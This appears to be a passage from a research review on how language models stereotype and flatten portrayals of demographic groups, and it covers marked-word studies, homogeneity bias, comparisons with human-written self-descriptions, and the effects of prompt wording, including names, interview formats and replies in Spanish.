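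The emphasis on identity in the self-descriptions carried over to the characters. "Culture" was significant for Middle Eastern characters, and "identity", "acceptance" and "belonging" for nonbinary ones. Some of the exoticism also carried over, with Asian characters practising martial arts and Middle Eastern characters living near deserts and in villages. "Independent" again marked women, along with "career" and "dreams". Resilience appeared in the words "determined", "worked" and "hard" for Latine characters, but no such word was significant for Black women, the group that resilience had marked most clearly in the self-descriptions.

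Words about appearance largely disappeared from the lists for stories, including "petite", "almond-shaped", "curvaceous" and "hijab". A request for a description invites more details of appearance than a request for a story, which needs events, so a study of self-descriptions alone probably exaggerates how often a model mentions looks. However, there were only 30 stories per group, so the missing words are not conclusive.

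### How alike the portrayals of one group are

The charge that models essentialize some groups is partly a claim that they describe members of those groups in much the same way while varying their descriptions of members of other groups. Social psychologists have long studied a similar bias in people, who tend to see members of other groups as more alike than members of their own. Status also matters, since members of dominant groups see subordinate groups as more uniform, and members of subordinate groups often see their own group that way too.

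Lee, Montgomery and Lai (2024), in *Large Language Models Portray Socially Subordinate Groups as More Homogeneous*, tested a GPT-3.5 model from July 2023 for this bias. They requested thirteen kinds of 30-word text, including biographies, self-introductions and horror stories, about African, Asian, Hispanic and White American men and women. They drew 500 texts for each combination, or 52,000 in all. The language model BERT turned each text into an embedding, and they compared every two texts from the same prompt by cosine similarity:

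cos(**a**, **b**) = (**a** · **b**)/(|**a**| |**b**|)

Here **a** and **b** are the two embeddings, and a value of 1 means they point in the same direction. Five hundred texts yield 124,750 pairs. The two most similar stories about African American men both opened with "In a world divided by prejudice", and the hero defied stereotypes in one and shattered them in the other.

Texts about African Americans were more alike than texts about White Americans by 0.33 standard deviations. The gap was 0.31 for Asian Americans and 0.18 for Hispanic Americans. If the similarities followed bell curves of equal width, a gap of 0.33 would mean that a random pair of texts about African Americans was more alike than a random pair about White Americans roughly 59 percent of the time (50 percent would mean no difference). Texts about women were more alike than texts about men by only 0.037, which corresponds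 to 51 percent. The published margins of error are too small, because they treat all pairs as independent even though each text appears in 499 of them. But the racial gaps also appeared with six other ways of computing the embeddings, which is better evidence than a small margin of error. The gender gap was less stable, and among Asian and White Americans it reversed with some embedding models.

A shared topic could make the texts about minority groups more alike. GPT-3.5 wrote about hardship more often when the character belonged to a minority, and stories of hardship resemble one another. Lee and colleagues therefore separated the texts about hardship from the rest. Minority groups' texts were more alike in both sets, so topic explains only part of the difference.

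Lee's next study cast doubt on the measurement itself. An embedding model may have biases of its own, so *Probability of Differentiation Reveals Brittleness of Homogeneity Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) did without one. GPT-4 supplied single words or short expressions for 18 features of everyday situations, and the study compared the probability that two answers drawn at random would differ. If *p*ᵢ is the share of answer *i*, this probability is

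*PD* = 1 − Σ *p*ᵢ²

The value is 0.75 when four answers are equally common, and 0.48 when one makes up 70 percent and the others 10 percent each. Across five studies, the differences between groups varied greatly with the situation and the wording of the prompt, which suggested that the earlier result might have come from the embedding models. But a single word leaves little room for a stock plot such as triumph over prejudice, so both results may be right about different kinds of text.

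Newer models also show the gap in longer texts. *Token Sampling Uncertainty Does Not Explain Homogeneity Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) compared stories from six models, including GPT-4.1. Five models showed a difference in similarity by race, and five showed one by gender. Changing the temperature did not remove these differences, and differences in next-token uncertainty between groups did not explain them.

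These comparisons still rely on embeddings. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), which reanalyses the claim that language models give nearly interchangeable answers to open-ended questions, points out that nobody has validated embedding similarity against human judgement for current models and realistic prompts. Asking another language model to rate the similarity does not solve this, because such models are biased towards text that resembles their own. A comparison between groups is somewhat safer than an absolute claim, since an error that affects all groups equally cancels out. An error that affects groups differently would remain, for example if the embedding model placed any two texts containing "African American" close together.

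Lutz and colleagues blanked out identity words so that those words wouldn't create differences between groups, and they still found differences in the five open models they tested in 2025. Self-descriptions of nonbinary people had the least variety and the most marked words, while men's were among the most varied. Middle Eastern and Hispanic people's self-descriptions were less varied than those of other racial groups. Wang and colleagues found that models' answers were less diverse than people's for every group they studied.

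### Newer models, other languages and other attributes

Resilience also appears as a theme in texts about disability. In *Shiny Stories, Hidden Struggles* (2026), models wrote social media posts as people with disabilities and as people in general. The posts written as disabled people used words such as "proud" and "victory", often close to words for negative emotions. They tended to move from a challenge through growth to acceptance, a pattern largely absent from the other posts. They focused on coping with disability and included little about other parts of life, such as work and leisure.

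*Contrastive Analysis of Linguistic Representations in Large Language Model Outputs* (2026) had Llama 3.3 write closely matched stories in Spanish, such as one about a blind person in a work meeting and one about a person with glasses in the same meeting. The phrases that contributed most to the difference between the stories were about becoming an inspiration, reaching one's goals and the idea that anyone can overcome. Disabled people call this kind of story "inspiration porn" because it uses their lives to encourage everybody else. The test was small and only a proof of concept, but the portrayals closely resemble GPT-3.5's portrayals of Black women.

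The broadest evidence on frontier models comes from the multilingual stories that Le Jeune and colleagues collected. All 23 models disproportionately gave nonbinary characters jobs in the arts and creative industries. "Creative" and "art" were already marked words for nonbinary people in GPT-3.5's 2022 portrayals. Twelve models linked Jewish characters to finance, and a quarter of the harmful associations appeared in at least half of the models. More capable models did no better, as a model's public ranking correlated weakly but positively with its number of harmful associations.

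The language of the prompt changed which stereotypes appeared. About half of a model's harmful associations appeared in only one or two languages. In English, models tended to describe Latin American immigrants as less educated. French, Italian and Dutch prompts had many associations in common. Models generally produced fewer harmful associations about a group in languages where it was the majority, and more where it was a protected minority. Christians were an exception, with more harmful associations in the languages of mostly Christian societies. Le Jeune and colleagues suggest that "Christian" may refer to a more specific and stigmatized group in those languages, such as working-class Latin American immigrants in English.

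Some studies set outside the United States found much less flattering portrayals. *FairI Tales* (2025) tested models on Indian identities, including caste. When models had to choose who fitted a scenario about crime, they picked Dalits, the group at the bottom of the traditional caste order, nearly 70 percent of the time that Dalits were an option. They picked Brahmins, the group at the top, less than 35 percent of the time. Models also made stereotyped associations more often for Dalits (nearly 72 percent, against 40 percent for Brahmins), and low-status work was prominent among these. The two groups' results differed little in everyday scenarios such as community events. *Comparing diversity, negativity, and stereotypes in Chinese-language AI technologies* (2024) collected Chinese descriptions of 240 social groups and asked two models, Qwen and Ernie, whether they agreed with the descriptions.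 Qwen agreed more often, including with negative views.

The format of these tests probably accounts for some of the difference in tone, because a model that must choose a suspect cannot respond with praise. Ruby Ostrow and Adam Lopez found, in *LLMs Reproduce Stereotypes of Sexual and Gender Minorities*, that survey questions about social perceptions brought out more negative stereotypes of these minorities. The pleasant tone of the 2023 portrayals is therefore poor evidence that a model has no hostile associations.

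It is harder to say which patterns have faded, because most of the newer studies changed the task as well as the model. There was some improvement within GPT-3.5, where OpenAI's text-davinci-002 clearly produced more stereotypes than its successor, text-davinci-003. Gender stereotypes about work may also have weakened in one direction. Only three of Le Jeune and colleagues' 23 models disproportionately gave women administrative jobs, although characters in administrative support jobs were still disproportionately women in all ten languages. When the same models rated how harmful each association was, their ratings were stricter than the human raters' on gender, which fairness research has studied for years, and more lenient on age, religion, immigration status, education and income.

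## How the portrayals differ from what people write

Researchers need texts written by people to tell whether a model calls imagined Black women resilient more often than Black women call themselves that. Several teams have collected such texts.

### Counting stereotype words

*Marked Personas* (2023) compared GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's portrayals of Black and White people with texts that Black and White Americans had written for the 2022 experiment on portrayed identities. Cheng and colleagues counted how many words in each set were on Ghavami and Peplau's lists of Black and White stereotypes. Listed words made up a larger share of the models' texts than of the people's, and the same was true of ChatGPT's portrayals.

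However, the models used a narrower range of the listed words than people did, and only words that sound favourable or at least not negative, such as "tall" and "athletic". A model can therefore score higher than people on this measure without using any of the insults on the list.

GPT-4 used more words from the Black list when describing Black people and more from the White list when describing White people. ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 both used more words from the Black list for White people than for Black people. So a high count does not always mean that a model associates the stereotype with the group.

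The comparison covers only two races, and people and models didn't always answer the same request. Everyone who wrote as a person of the other race was told to convince readers, but only one of the models' six prompts included this instruction, so it is unlikely to explain why the models used more listed words. A bigger problem is that the models' prompts always named a race, while the request to people who described themselves didn't mention race, so some of the gap may come from naming it.

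Subject matter may also explain some of the difference. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote a great deal about bodies, which makes words like "tall" and "athletic" more likely. Someone who describes herself through her job and her children will use few such words, whatever she believes about race. Counting listed words can't distinguish a more stereotyped text from one that says more about appearance.

### Closer to members or to outsiders

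Wang and colleagues (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2025) made a much larger comparison that did not depend on a word list. They recruited 3,200 people in the United States. For each of sixteen identities, 100 members answered as themselves, and 100 non-members wrote out-group imitations, answering as if they belonged to the group. The identities covered race, gender, four combinations of the two, three generations, and disability, which included attention deficit disorder and impaired vision.

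Wang and colleagues sampled GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama-2-Chat and Wizard Vicuna Uncensored in July and August 2023. The developer of Wizard Vicuna Uncensored had removed moralizing answers from its training data. Each prompt told the model to speak from the perspective of a person with the given identity "living in America", and each model gave 100 answers per identity and question.

The researchers expected the models' portrayals of a group to resemble what outsiders write about it, because few web pages state their author's race or disability, and text that names a group often comes from people outside it.

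To test this, they used six measures of closeness. One of them turns every answer into an embedding and finds, for each of the model's answers, the most similar answer by a member and the most similar answer by an outsider. If *d*ᵢₙ and *d*ₒᵤₜ are the average distances to these two, *s*ᵢₙ and *s*ₒᵤₜ their standard deviations, and *n* the number of model answers, the test statistic is

*t* = (*d*ᵢₙ − *d*ₒᵤₜ)/√(*s*ᵢₙ²/*n* + *s*ₒᵤₜ²/*n*)

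A positive *t* means the model's answers are closer to the outsiders'. Suppose the average distance is 0.30 to the nearest member and 0.27 to the nearest outsider, and both standard deviations are 0.10. With 100 answers, *t* is about 2.1, which is barely statistically significant. A significant result can therefore come from a fairly small difference.

The second measure averages the distance over all pairs of answers instead of taking the nearest. The third and fourth work like the first two but compare answers by shared words and word pairs instead of embeddings. For the last two, each answer receives a score from 1 to 5 on a quality such as how challenging it makes the group's life seem. One compares average scores. The other is the Wasserstein distance, the share of answers that would have to move to turn one set of scores into the other, multiplied by how far they would move.

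Four models and six measures gave each group 24 comparisons per question. For "What is it like to be…", the models' answers were significantly closer to outsiders' answers in 23 of 24 comparisons for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for nonbinary people. Wang and colleagues highlighted only these groups on this question.

They also asked for political opinions. For each set of identities, they chose the two topics on which its groups differed most in a large election survey, which gave 48 comparisons per group. The models' answers were closer to those of outsiders in 32 comparisons for nonbinary people, 27 each for Generation Z and people with impaired vision, and 26 for women, but only 15 for White people. In one answer about immigration, GPT-4, speaking as a person with impaired vision, gave the disability as the reason for its opinion, mentioning "not being able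 to fully see the images of crowds at the border".

A third type of question asked the models to judge whether messages were toxic, or to reword gloomy messages positively. On these questions, the models' answers did not lean towards those of outsiders. The named identity made little difference to either people's or models' answers.

The counts of 23, 18 and 16 are less conclusive than they look. The six measures all use the same answers, so the 24 comparisons are far from independent. Members and outsiders also often wrote much the same things. The differences between them were clearest for Black people and Black women, but the models leaned most towards outsiders for other groups. A person imagining someone else's life has few anecdotes to tell, and so does a model, so some of the similarity may come from shared vagueness rather than shared misconceptions.

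Some participants also seem to have used a chatbot. One researcher read eight sets of 100 human answers to the "What is it like to be…" question and estimated how many came from a language model. For nonbinary people, the estimate was six of the outsiders' answers and two of the members'. For women it was eight of the outsiders' and none of the members', and for men it was none of the outsiders' and five of the members'. Wang and colleagues found no reliable way to filter these answers out, so they kept them in the data. A few such answers from outsiders could be the closest match for many of the models' answers, which would make the models look more like outsiders than they are. This may have affected the result for nonbinary people. The eight sets did not include those for White people or people with impaired vision.

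For the racial groups and the combinations of race and gender, outsiders tended to make life sound more challenging than members did, and the models made it sound more challenging still. GPT-4 overstated the difficulty more for White men and women than for Black men and women. Simply copying outsiders could not produce this extra exaggeration. However, people rated how challenging their own answers made life seem, while GPT-3.5 rated the models' answers after seeing three examples, so the change of rater may explain some of the gap between people and models.

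### Less variety than people

Wang and colleagues used the same data to test for flattening, which means producing less variety within a group than its real members show. They measured how many of an answer's words and word pairs were rare in the other 99 answers, the average distance between embeddings, their total variance, and how many of the five possible scores appeared at least once. The models' answers were less varied than members' own on nearly every measure, for every group and all four models. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 typically covered only three of the five scores in 100 answers.

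Two of these measures may be equivalent, because the average cosine distance between answers equals their total variance if every embedding has length 1, as many embedding programs ensure. But the other two measures work differently and lead to the same conclusion.

When asked about being nonbinary, the models repeatedly described the difficulty of having one's pronouns ignored. They left out other things that nonbinary participants wrote about. One participant wrote, "I identify as transmasculine and use both he/him and they/them pronouns", and another described misconceptions about who counts as nonbinary. The models described a real complaint, but a reader of their answers would think that everyone in the group had it in the same form.

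The comparison is somewhat unfair because a hundred women differ in age, income, religion and temperament, whereas the model received the same short prompt a hundred times and had to generate any variation itself. It predictably generated too little, but a company that replaces a hundred interviews with a hundred calls to a model will have the same problem.

### Names, temperature and other personas

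Wang and colleagues tried three remedies. The first replaced the group label with a name. Online texts often include their author's name, so a name might lead the model towards what members of that group write. The names included Darnell Pierre and Ebony Washington for a Black man and woman, and Connor Miller and Emily Miller for a White man and woman.

Using names instead of labels often brought the models' answers closer to those of Black men and women, with exceptions such as Llama-2's answers as Black men. Names helped less for White men and women. The prompts with names, unlike those with labels, also included an instruction to "speak exactly like" the person, so the names may not account for all of the improvement. Lutz and colleagues later tested names on newer models. Names can't indicate that someone is nonbinary or has impaired vision, so they can't help with two of the groups with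 the clearest problem.

The second remedy was a higher temperature. GPT-4's answers at temperatures of 1.0 and 1.2 were less varied than people's. At 1.4 they contained more unusual words than people's, but only because they had become gibberish. People's answers were still more varied on the other three measures. Wizard Vicuna Uncensored became incoherent at 1.8, with the same result. A higher temperature raises the chance of unlikely words even where only one word makes sense, and it doesn't widen the range of life stories the model can produce.

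The third remedy was meant for researchers who only want a wide range of ideas, such as ways a product could cause harm. Wang and colleagues replaced demographic groups with Myers-Briggs personality types, political leanings, star signs or short invented biographies. One biography included a cat named George and a favourite meal of chicken and rice. The models commented on a friend's plan to move to another planet, listed possible harms of an app for renting personalities, and gave their views on technology in therapy. Wang and colleagues collected 99 answers for each kind of persona, 33 from each of three personas.

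One of the measures was the Vendi score, which estimates how many truly different answers a set contains. It starts from a table of the similarities between every two answers. If λᵢ are the eigenvalues of that table after division by the number of answers, the score is

*VS* = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

The score would be 3 if 99 answers consisted of three completely different texts, each repeated 33 times, and 99 if no two answers had anything in common.

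Every model could produce its widest range of answers without a demographic group in the prompt. The invented biographies usually produced the widest range, except with Wizard Vicuna Uncensored, for which star signs and personality types worked well. Answers given with a biography often repeated details from it, which inflated at least one of the measures.

This result is useful for brainstorming, but it does not show whether the answers are accurate, because Wang and colleagues did not compare them with people's. Naming a star sign widened the range of answers, even though being a Gemini should have no bearing on someone's opinion of chatbots in therapy. A wide range is therefore no evidence that a model represents the people named in the prompt.

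### Whether newer models can escape these limits

Wang and colleagues argue that newer models cannot easily overcome either problem, because both come from how developers train the models. The models learn from text that seldom identifies its author, and the training objective rewards them for predicting likely text. Wang and colleagues note that their claim does not cover other kinds of training, such as pretraining that uses human feedback or a dataset that links texts to their authors' identities.

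The first cause is plausible for later models too, since they also learn from large amounts of web text. The second is doubtful. The usual training objective is cross-entropy. If *p*ᵢ is the true share of answer *i* and *q*ᵢ the probability that the model gives it, the model's average penalty is

*H*(*p*, *q*) = −Σ *p*ᵢ ln *q*ᵢ

Suppose 70 percent of the texts in the training data give one answer and 30 percent give another. A model that assigns them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 has a cross-entropy penalty of 0.61. A model that exaggerates the common answer, assigning 0.95 and 0.05, has a penalty of 0.93. The penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match the true shares, so minimizing it doesn't favor dropping minority answers. At a temperature of 1, a perfectly trained model would reproduce all the variety in its data, which may differ from the variety within the group.

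Instruction tuning is a more likely cause of flattening. In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) had models rate texts on a five-point scale, comparing models trained only to continue text with their instruction-tuned versions. They measured how evenly each model spread its probability over the five points, from 0 (all on one point) to 1 (perfectly even). The average fell from 0.92 before instruction tuning to 0.27 after it. The untuned models' probabilities were probably spread too evenly to reflect human variety, but the narrowing came with the later training, which developers can change more easily than the whole web. Wang and colleagues themselves suspected that OpenAI's alignment training had made GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 especially flat.

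Studies of later models still find less variety in their portrayals than in what people write. In *A Tale of Two Identities*, Narayanan Venkit, Li and colleagues (2026) asked 126 Americans six open questions, including "Please describe yourself" and questions about their average day, values and skills. In May 2025 they gave the same questions to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek v2.5. Each model answered as an imagined counterpart to each participant under four prompts, which ranged from naming only the participant's race to giving a full profile with age, gender, occupation, nationality and relationship status. This produced 1,512 imagined people to compare with the participants.

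People of every race wrote mostly about work, family, time and the things they like, while the models wrote far more about race and culture. The words that distinguished the models' portrayals of Black people from those of White people included "resilience", "jazz", "justice" and "Atlanta". For Hispanic people they included "abuela" (grandmother), "salsa" and "roots", and for Asian people "immigrant", "heritage" and "kimchi". Narayanan Venkit and colleagues report that people did not use words such as "heritage" and "resilience". This partly answers the question about resilience, although only 28 of the participants were Black, and they included men as well as women.

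The words people wrote also differed by group, but not in the same ways as the models' portrayals. "Analytical" and "tech" were among the words that distinguished Black participants from White ones. For Asian participants, the list included "math" and "anime", which a critic might have called stereotypes if a model had produced them. There were only 26 Asian participants, so one or two people could put a word on the list. Still, a word that fits a stereotype can also be one that members of the group use about themselves.

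The models' texts were also more positive. On a scale from −1 to 1, a sentiment classifier scored the portrayals of Hispanic people at 0.81 on average and what Hispanic people wrote at 0.48.

For every race, the models' texts were less varied than what people wrote, and the gap was much larger for some races than for others. The table gives the scores for prompts that named only the race. Each score is based on the distance between the embeddings of each pair of texts about a group, and a higher score means more variety.

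| Group | Models' texts | People's texts |
|---|---|---|
| White | 1.68 | 1.92 |
| Black | 1.39 | 1.88 |
| Hispanic or Latino | 1.19 | 1.97 |
| Asian | 1.11 | 1.86 |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 1.10 | 1.91 |

The scores are probably twice the average distance, since an average over this many texts can't be much above 1, but the doubling doesn't affect the comparison. People's texts were about equally varied in every group, and the models came close to this variety only for White people. Studies without human texts can show that a model describes some groups more uniformly than others, but not whether the groups themselves differ in this way. Repeated group names and cultural words may account for part of the models' uniformity.

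The participants took a survey that asked how people express their identities but did not ask them to write as members of a race, while every prompt given to the models named a race. The comparison is therefore a poor test of how a model would describe someone if race had not come up, but a good test of portrayals meant to be used in place of people, because prompts for that purpose usually name the group.

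Self-descriptions also have an advantage over portrayals, since people know their own lives. *The Impostor is Among Us* (2025) removes this advantage by having people invent someone too. Ten specialists in human-computer interaction, all with little experience of the task, each wrote a profile of an imaginary user. Readers compared these with ten profiles by a language model and could tell the two kinds apart. They found the model's profiles clearer, more informative and more consistent, but also more positive and more stereotypical, which made them seem generic. Twenty profiles are a small sample, but they suggest that self-knowledge does not fully explain the gap between portrayals and self-descriptions.

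### Speaking as a member and predicting a group

In all these studies, the question gave the model something to connect with the group. *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Zhao, Guilbeault and Goldberg, 2026) instead used four Rorschach inkblots and eight pieces of abstract art, which have no accepted meaning. In the study, 300 people looked at four pictures each and wrote down three objects, three concepts and a feeling that came to mind. GPT-4o mini and the 11-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 did the same after a prompt such as "You are a Republican".

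Other participants, 300 for each pair of groups, predicted what the two groups would see. The pairs were Republicans and Democrats, men and women, extroverts and introverts, city and country people, and morning and night people. To encourage participants to look for differences between the groups, the instructions falsely claimed that research had found some. The models made the same predictions.

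The first question was how varied the answers were. Zhao and colleagues measured this with Shannon entropy:

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

where *p*ᵢ is the share of answers that are word *i*. Four equally common words give an entropy of 2, and a single repeated word gives 0. People's answers had higher entropy than the models' for every pair of groups and in both tasks. Temperatures from 0.3 to 1.0 made no difference to this result.

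The second question was whether the answers revealed the group. A language model read each set of words and guessed which of the two groups it came from, so random guessing would be right half the time. The table gives the range of GPT-4o mini's accuracy over the five pairs.

| Source of the answers | Speaking for oneself or as a group member | Predicting what a group would see |
|---|---|---|
| People | 49–60% | 65–78% |
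| GPT-4o mini | 51–77% | 85–100% |
| Llama 3.2 | 60–81% | 79–97% |

What people saw in the pictures was almost unrelated to their group. When they predicted what others would see, they exaggerated the differences, but their predictions still varied. When GPT-4o mini answered as a group member, its answers also differed little by party or gender, though they differed more by personality. When it instead predicted what extroverts and introverts would see, its predictions for the two groups were nearly always distinguishable, although there was no comparable difference between the answers of actual extroverts and introverts. Zhao and colleagues call this "stereotype hallucination", because the predicted differences have no basis in what the groups saw.

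The classifier was also a language model, so it could recognize only differences that matched its learned associations with each group. An accuracy near 50 percent therefore means that the answers fitted no familiar stereotype, though the groups may still have seen different things. Using Llama 3.2 as the classifier gave broadly similar results.

Telling GPT-4o mini to speak as a Republican did not by itself make it report Republican things in an inkblot. The sharp stereotypes appeared when the question was about the group, as in the prediction task. "Imagine you are an Asian woman. Describe yourself" asks for a first-person answer, but it asks about the imagined woman herself and says nothing about her except her group. In that respect it is probably closer to the prediction task.

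Zhao and colleagues also addressed the objection that repeating one prompt cannot produce as much variety as asking hundreds of different people. They gave GPT-4o mini one participant's actual answers to three of the pictures and had it predict that person's answers to the fourth. The predicted answers varied more than those produced with a group label alone, but they were still clearly more alike than people's. Three earlier answers provide little information about a person, and both models in the study are small by current standards. Still, the result suggests that a lack of personal detail explains only part of the flattening.

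### Differences between groups on fixed scales

The free-text studies mostly find that models exaggerate the differences between groups, but fixed questions can produce the opposite. *Necessary for What?* (2026) examined models that answered survey questions in place of real respondents, using each respondent's demographic record. The models made groups look more alike than they are. They kept differences in people's circumstances but shrank or reversed differences in attitudes, most of all for religious and ethnic groups. The differences that did appear depended more on the group label in the prompt than on the individual respondent.

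*Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (2026) likewise found that personal details hardly affected models' ratings. An age difference of nearly 16 years changed the ratings by at most 0.22 points. Depending on the model, 45 to 71 percent of responses gave the top score of 6 to all three items about moral duty. In two conditions, Gemini 2.5 Pro's combined score on these items never varied.

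A demographic label can thus make a model write about heritage and resilience when it describes itself, yet barely change its ratings on a numerical scale. Both outcomes misrepresent the group, and a researcher who tests only one kind of answer will miss the other. Neither study compared models' answers with imitations of the group by outsiders, and neither did the audit of self-descriptions or the inkblot study. The later evidence therefore supports Wang and colleagues' prediction of flattening much better than their prediction that models will continue to resemble outsiders.

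Adding a group label does not reliably bring a model's ratings closer to the group's own. Occhipinti and colleagues tested this with 23 open models of 4 to 70 billion parameters, which rated the offensiveness, politeness and intimacy of short texts that 971 people had already rated. Without a label, all the models were closest to White and college-educated raters. Labels improved the match for ten of the eleven models without instruction tuning, but for only five of the twelve instruction-tuned ones. The average effect on the instruction-tuned models was close to zero because the match improved for White people and men but worsened for Black people, Asian people and women. Larger models did not benefit more from labels. The match worsened most on offensiveness, where labels moved the instruction-tuned models' ratings too far. On a scale from 0 to 1, Black raters' scores were 0.05 above the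 overall average, but the label "Black" raised the models' scores by 0.08. Women's scores were almost exactly average, yet the label "woman" raised the models' scores by 0.04.

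## How the wording of the prompt changes the portrayal

Most of the prompts described so far named the group outright, as in "an Asian woman". A researcher can also convey the group through a surname, or present the imagined person as someone answering an interviewer's questions. In the five open models that Lutz and colleagues tested in 2025, this wording often affected the number of stereotyped words more than the choice of group did.

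Beck, Schuff and colleagues (2024) had already found, in *Sensitivity, Performance, Robustness*, that the effect of a demographic profile varied widely with the wording of the prompt. They tested profiles on six model families and seven datasets of subjective judgements, such as whether a text is toxic. Lutz and colleagues then examined the parts of the wording separately.

### Nine ways to introduce the same person

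One study began with a review of 47 papers that had used language models to simulate people. The prompts differed in how they set up the imagined person (the role format) and how they signaled the group (the demographic cue). Thirty papers addressed the model directly ("You are…"), 14 asked it to think of somebody, and 4 used an interview. For the demographic cue, 26 used a group label, 12 a form-like field and 4 a name. Some papers used more than one kind.

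Crossing the three formats with the three cues gives nine types of prompt. For a Hispanic woman they look like this:

| Format | Group label | Form-like field | Name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | "You are a Hispanic woman." | "You are a person of race/ethnicity 'Hispanic' and gender 'female'." | "You are a person named Ms. Garcia." |
| Third person | "Think of a Hispanic woman." | "Think of a person of race/ethnicity 'Hispanic' and gender 'female'." | "Think of a person named Ms. Garcia." |
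| Interview | She has told an interviewer that she is a woman and Hispanic. | She has given her gender as "female" and her race or ethnicity as "Hispanic". | She has given her name as Ms. Garcia. |

The direct prompts continue with "How would you describe yourself?" and the third-person prompts with "How would she describe herself?". The interview prompts contain a short transcript in which an interviewer asks about gender and race, or about the name, and the interviewee answers. The transcript ends with a request for a self-description, and the model writes the reply.

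Lutz and colleagues wrote two phrasings of each type and applied them to nearly the same fifteen groups as *Marked Personas*, with "Hispanic" in place of "Latine". They tested Llama-3.3-70B, Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-2-32B, OLMo-2-7B and Gemma-3-27B, where the last number in each name is the model's size in billions of parameters. Each model answered every prompt 100 times, producing 27,000 self-descriptions. Each name prompt used ten surnames, with ten answers per surname, and the titles Mr., Ms. and Mx. indicated gender. The models also wrote short social media bios and answered survey questions.

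Pooled over all nine types of prompt, the marked words look much like those of 2023.

| Group | Some of the ten most frequent marked words |
|---|---|
| Asian women | heritage, petite, almond-shaped, golden, delicate |
| Black women | strength, resilience, sister, daughter, ancestors |
| Hispanic men | proud, family, salsa, mi, que |
| Middle Eastern men | hospitality, faith, ancient, heritage |
| White women | blonde, wavy, yoga, slender |
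| White men | outdoor, straightforward, stubble, beer, honesty |

GPT-4's list for Asian women also included "petite", "almond-shaped", "golden" and "delicate", so these associations are not unique to OpenAI's models. The lists for White people have become more specific, with yoga for women and beer for men.

### Interviews and names

In all five models, names produced fewer marked words than labels did, and interviews produced fewer than direct prompts. To separate the influences, Lutz and colleagues fitted a linear regression for each model:

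count = *b*₀ + *b*(cue) + *b*(format) + *b*(gender) + *b*(race) + *b*(task) + *b*(phrasing)

The count is the number of marked words for one group under one prompt. *b*₀ is the predicted count for the reference case, a bio of a White man under a direct prompt with a label. Every other *b* is how many marked words a departure from that case adds or removes.

| Model | Name instead of label | Form field instead of label | Interview instead of direct | Third person instead of direct |
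|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | −14.2 | −6.3 | −11.6 | −1.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −6.2 | −2.1 | −6.1 | +1.5 |
| OLMo-2-32B | −5.6 | −4.3 | −3.7 | −0.1 |
| OLMo-2-7B | −4.5 | −2.9 | −3.5 | −1.0 |
| Gemma-3-27B | −18.9 | −5.1 | −15.3 | +2.7 |

All the effects of names, form fields and interviews were statistically significant. Third-person wording had a significant effect in only two models, and those two effects were in opposite directions.

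For Llama-3.3-70B's self-descriptions of Hispanic women, the regression predicts about 31 marked words when the prompt is direct and uses a demographic label. Using a surname instead of the label lowers the prediction to 17, and using an interview instead of a direct prompt lowers it to 20. Making both changes lowers it to 5 if the two effects add up, but they may not, since a count cannot fall below zero.

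Self-descriptions within a group also mostly became more varied. Using names in the prompt increased the average distance between self-descriptions by 0.02 to 0.07 in every model. In the reference cases, that distance ranged from 0.30 to 0.51. The interview format increased it in three models and made no detectable difference in Llama-3.3-70B and Gemma-3-27B.

Lutz and colleagues suggest that small changes in wording lead a model to draw on different parts of what it has learned. The interview format may also help for a more specific reason. A woman who has just told an interviewer that she is Hispanic doesn't need to repeat it, so her next answer can be about her job or her friends. The prompt "You are a Hispanic woman" gives the model nothing else to describe. A researcher could test this explanation with a transcript that identifies the person by a name or a single label at the top, and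 in which the interviewer asks about race only after the self-description. If the explanation is right, the interview format should help less.

Some of the drop in marked words may be a statistical artifact. Less text yields fewer significant words, and the regressions do not adjust for the length or number of answers. Bios, which are short, had between 4 and 16 fewer marked words than self-descriptions. Interviews also caused more refusals and lapses into the Assistant's voice, especially in Gemma-3-27B. The researchers removed these before counting, so that model's interview portrayals sometimes rested on fewer texts. When the prompt uses names, a word that only one surname brings out can appear in at most a tenth of a group's answers, so it is less likely to reach significance. Lutz and colleagues checked that pooling the ten surnames did not create the extra variety, but they report no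 such check for marked words.

Names and interviews also narrowed the gaps between groups. Names lowered the standard deviation of the marked-word count across groups by 3.2 to 11.4 words, and interviews lowered it by 2.6 to 10.0. This narrowing is partly a result of the lower counts. If three groups have 30, 20 and 10 marked words and a new prompt halves every count, the standard deviation also halves, although the first group still has three times as many marked words as the last. Variety is a fairer test because it does not shrink towards zero, and the gaps in variety between groups narrowed significantly only in the two OLMo models.

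### Replies in Spanish

Every prompt was in English, but the models often answered in another language when the imagined person was Hispanic. Lutz and colleagues ran a language detector on every self-description and recorded the most probable language. The table gives the percentage of Hispanic self-descriptions that were not in English.

| Cue and format | Gemma-3-27B | OLMo-2-7B | OLMo-2-32B | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.3-70B |
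|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label, direct | 36.5 | 31.0 | 72.2 | 8.3 | 13.3 |
| Label, third person | 69.5 | 3.8 | 98.8 | 2.8 | 74.2 |
| Label, interview | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12.6 | 0 |
| Form field, direct | 22.8 | 2.7 | 6.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Form field, third person | 10.3 | 0.8 | 2.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Form field, interview | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4.4 | 0 |
| Name, highest of the three formats | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Averaged over models and prompts, the rate was 10.5 percent for Hispanic people and at most 0.8 percent for any other racial group. Lutz and colleagues interpret the switching as a form of the "perpetual foreigner" stereotype, which treats members of a minority as never fully belonging to the country they live in.

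Someone who receives a question in English will usually answer in English, wherever she lives, but a model that replies in Spanish 99 percent of the time almost never portrays a Hispanic woman who would do so. The wording of the prompts may partly explain the Spanish replies. The prompts for self-descriptions did not place the person in the United States, so she might live in Bogotá, and "Hispanic", unlike "Asian" or "Middle Eastern", refers to a single language.

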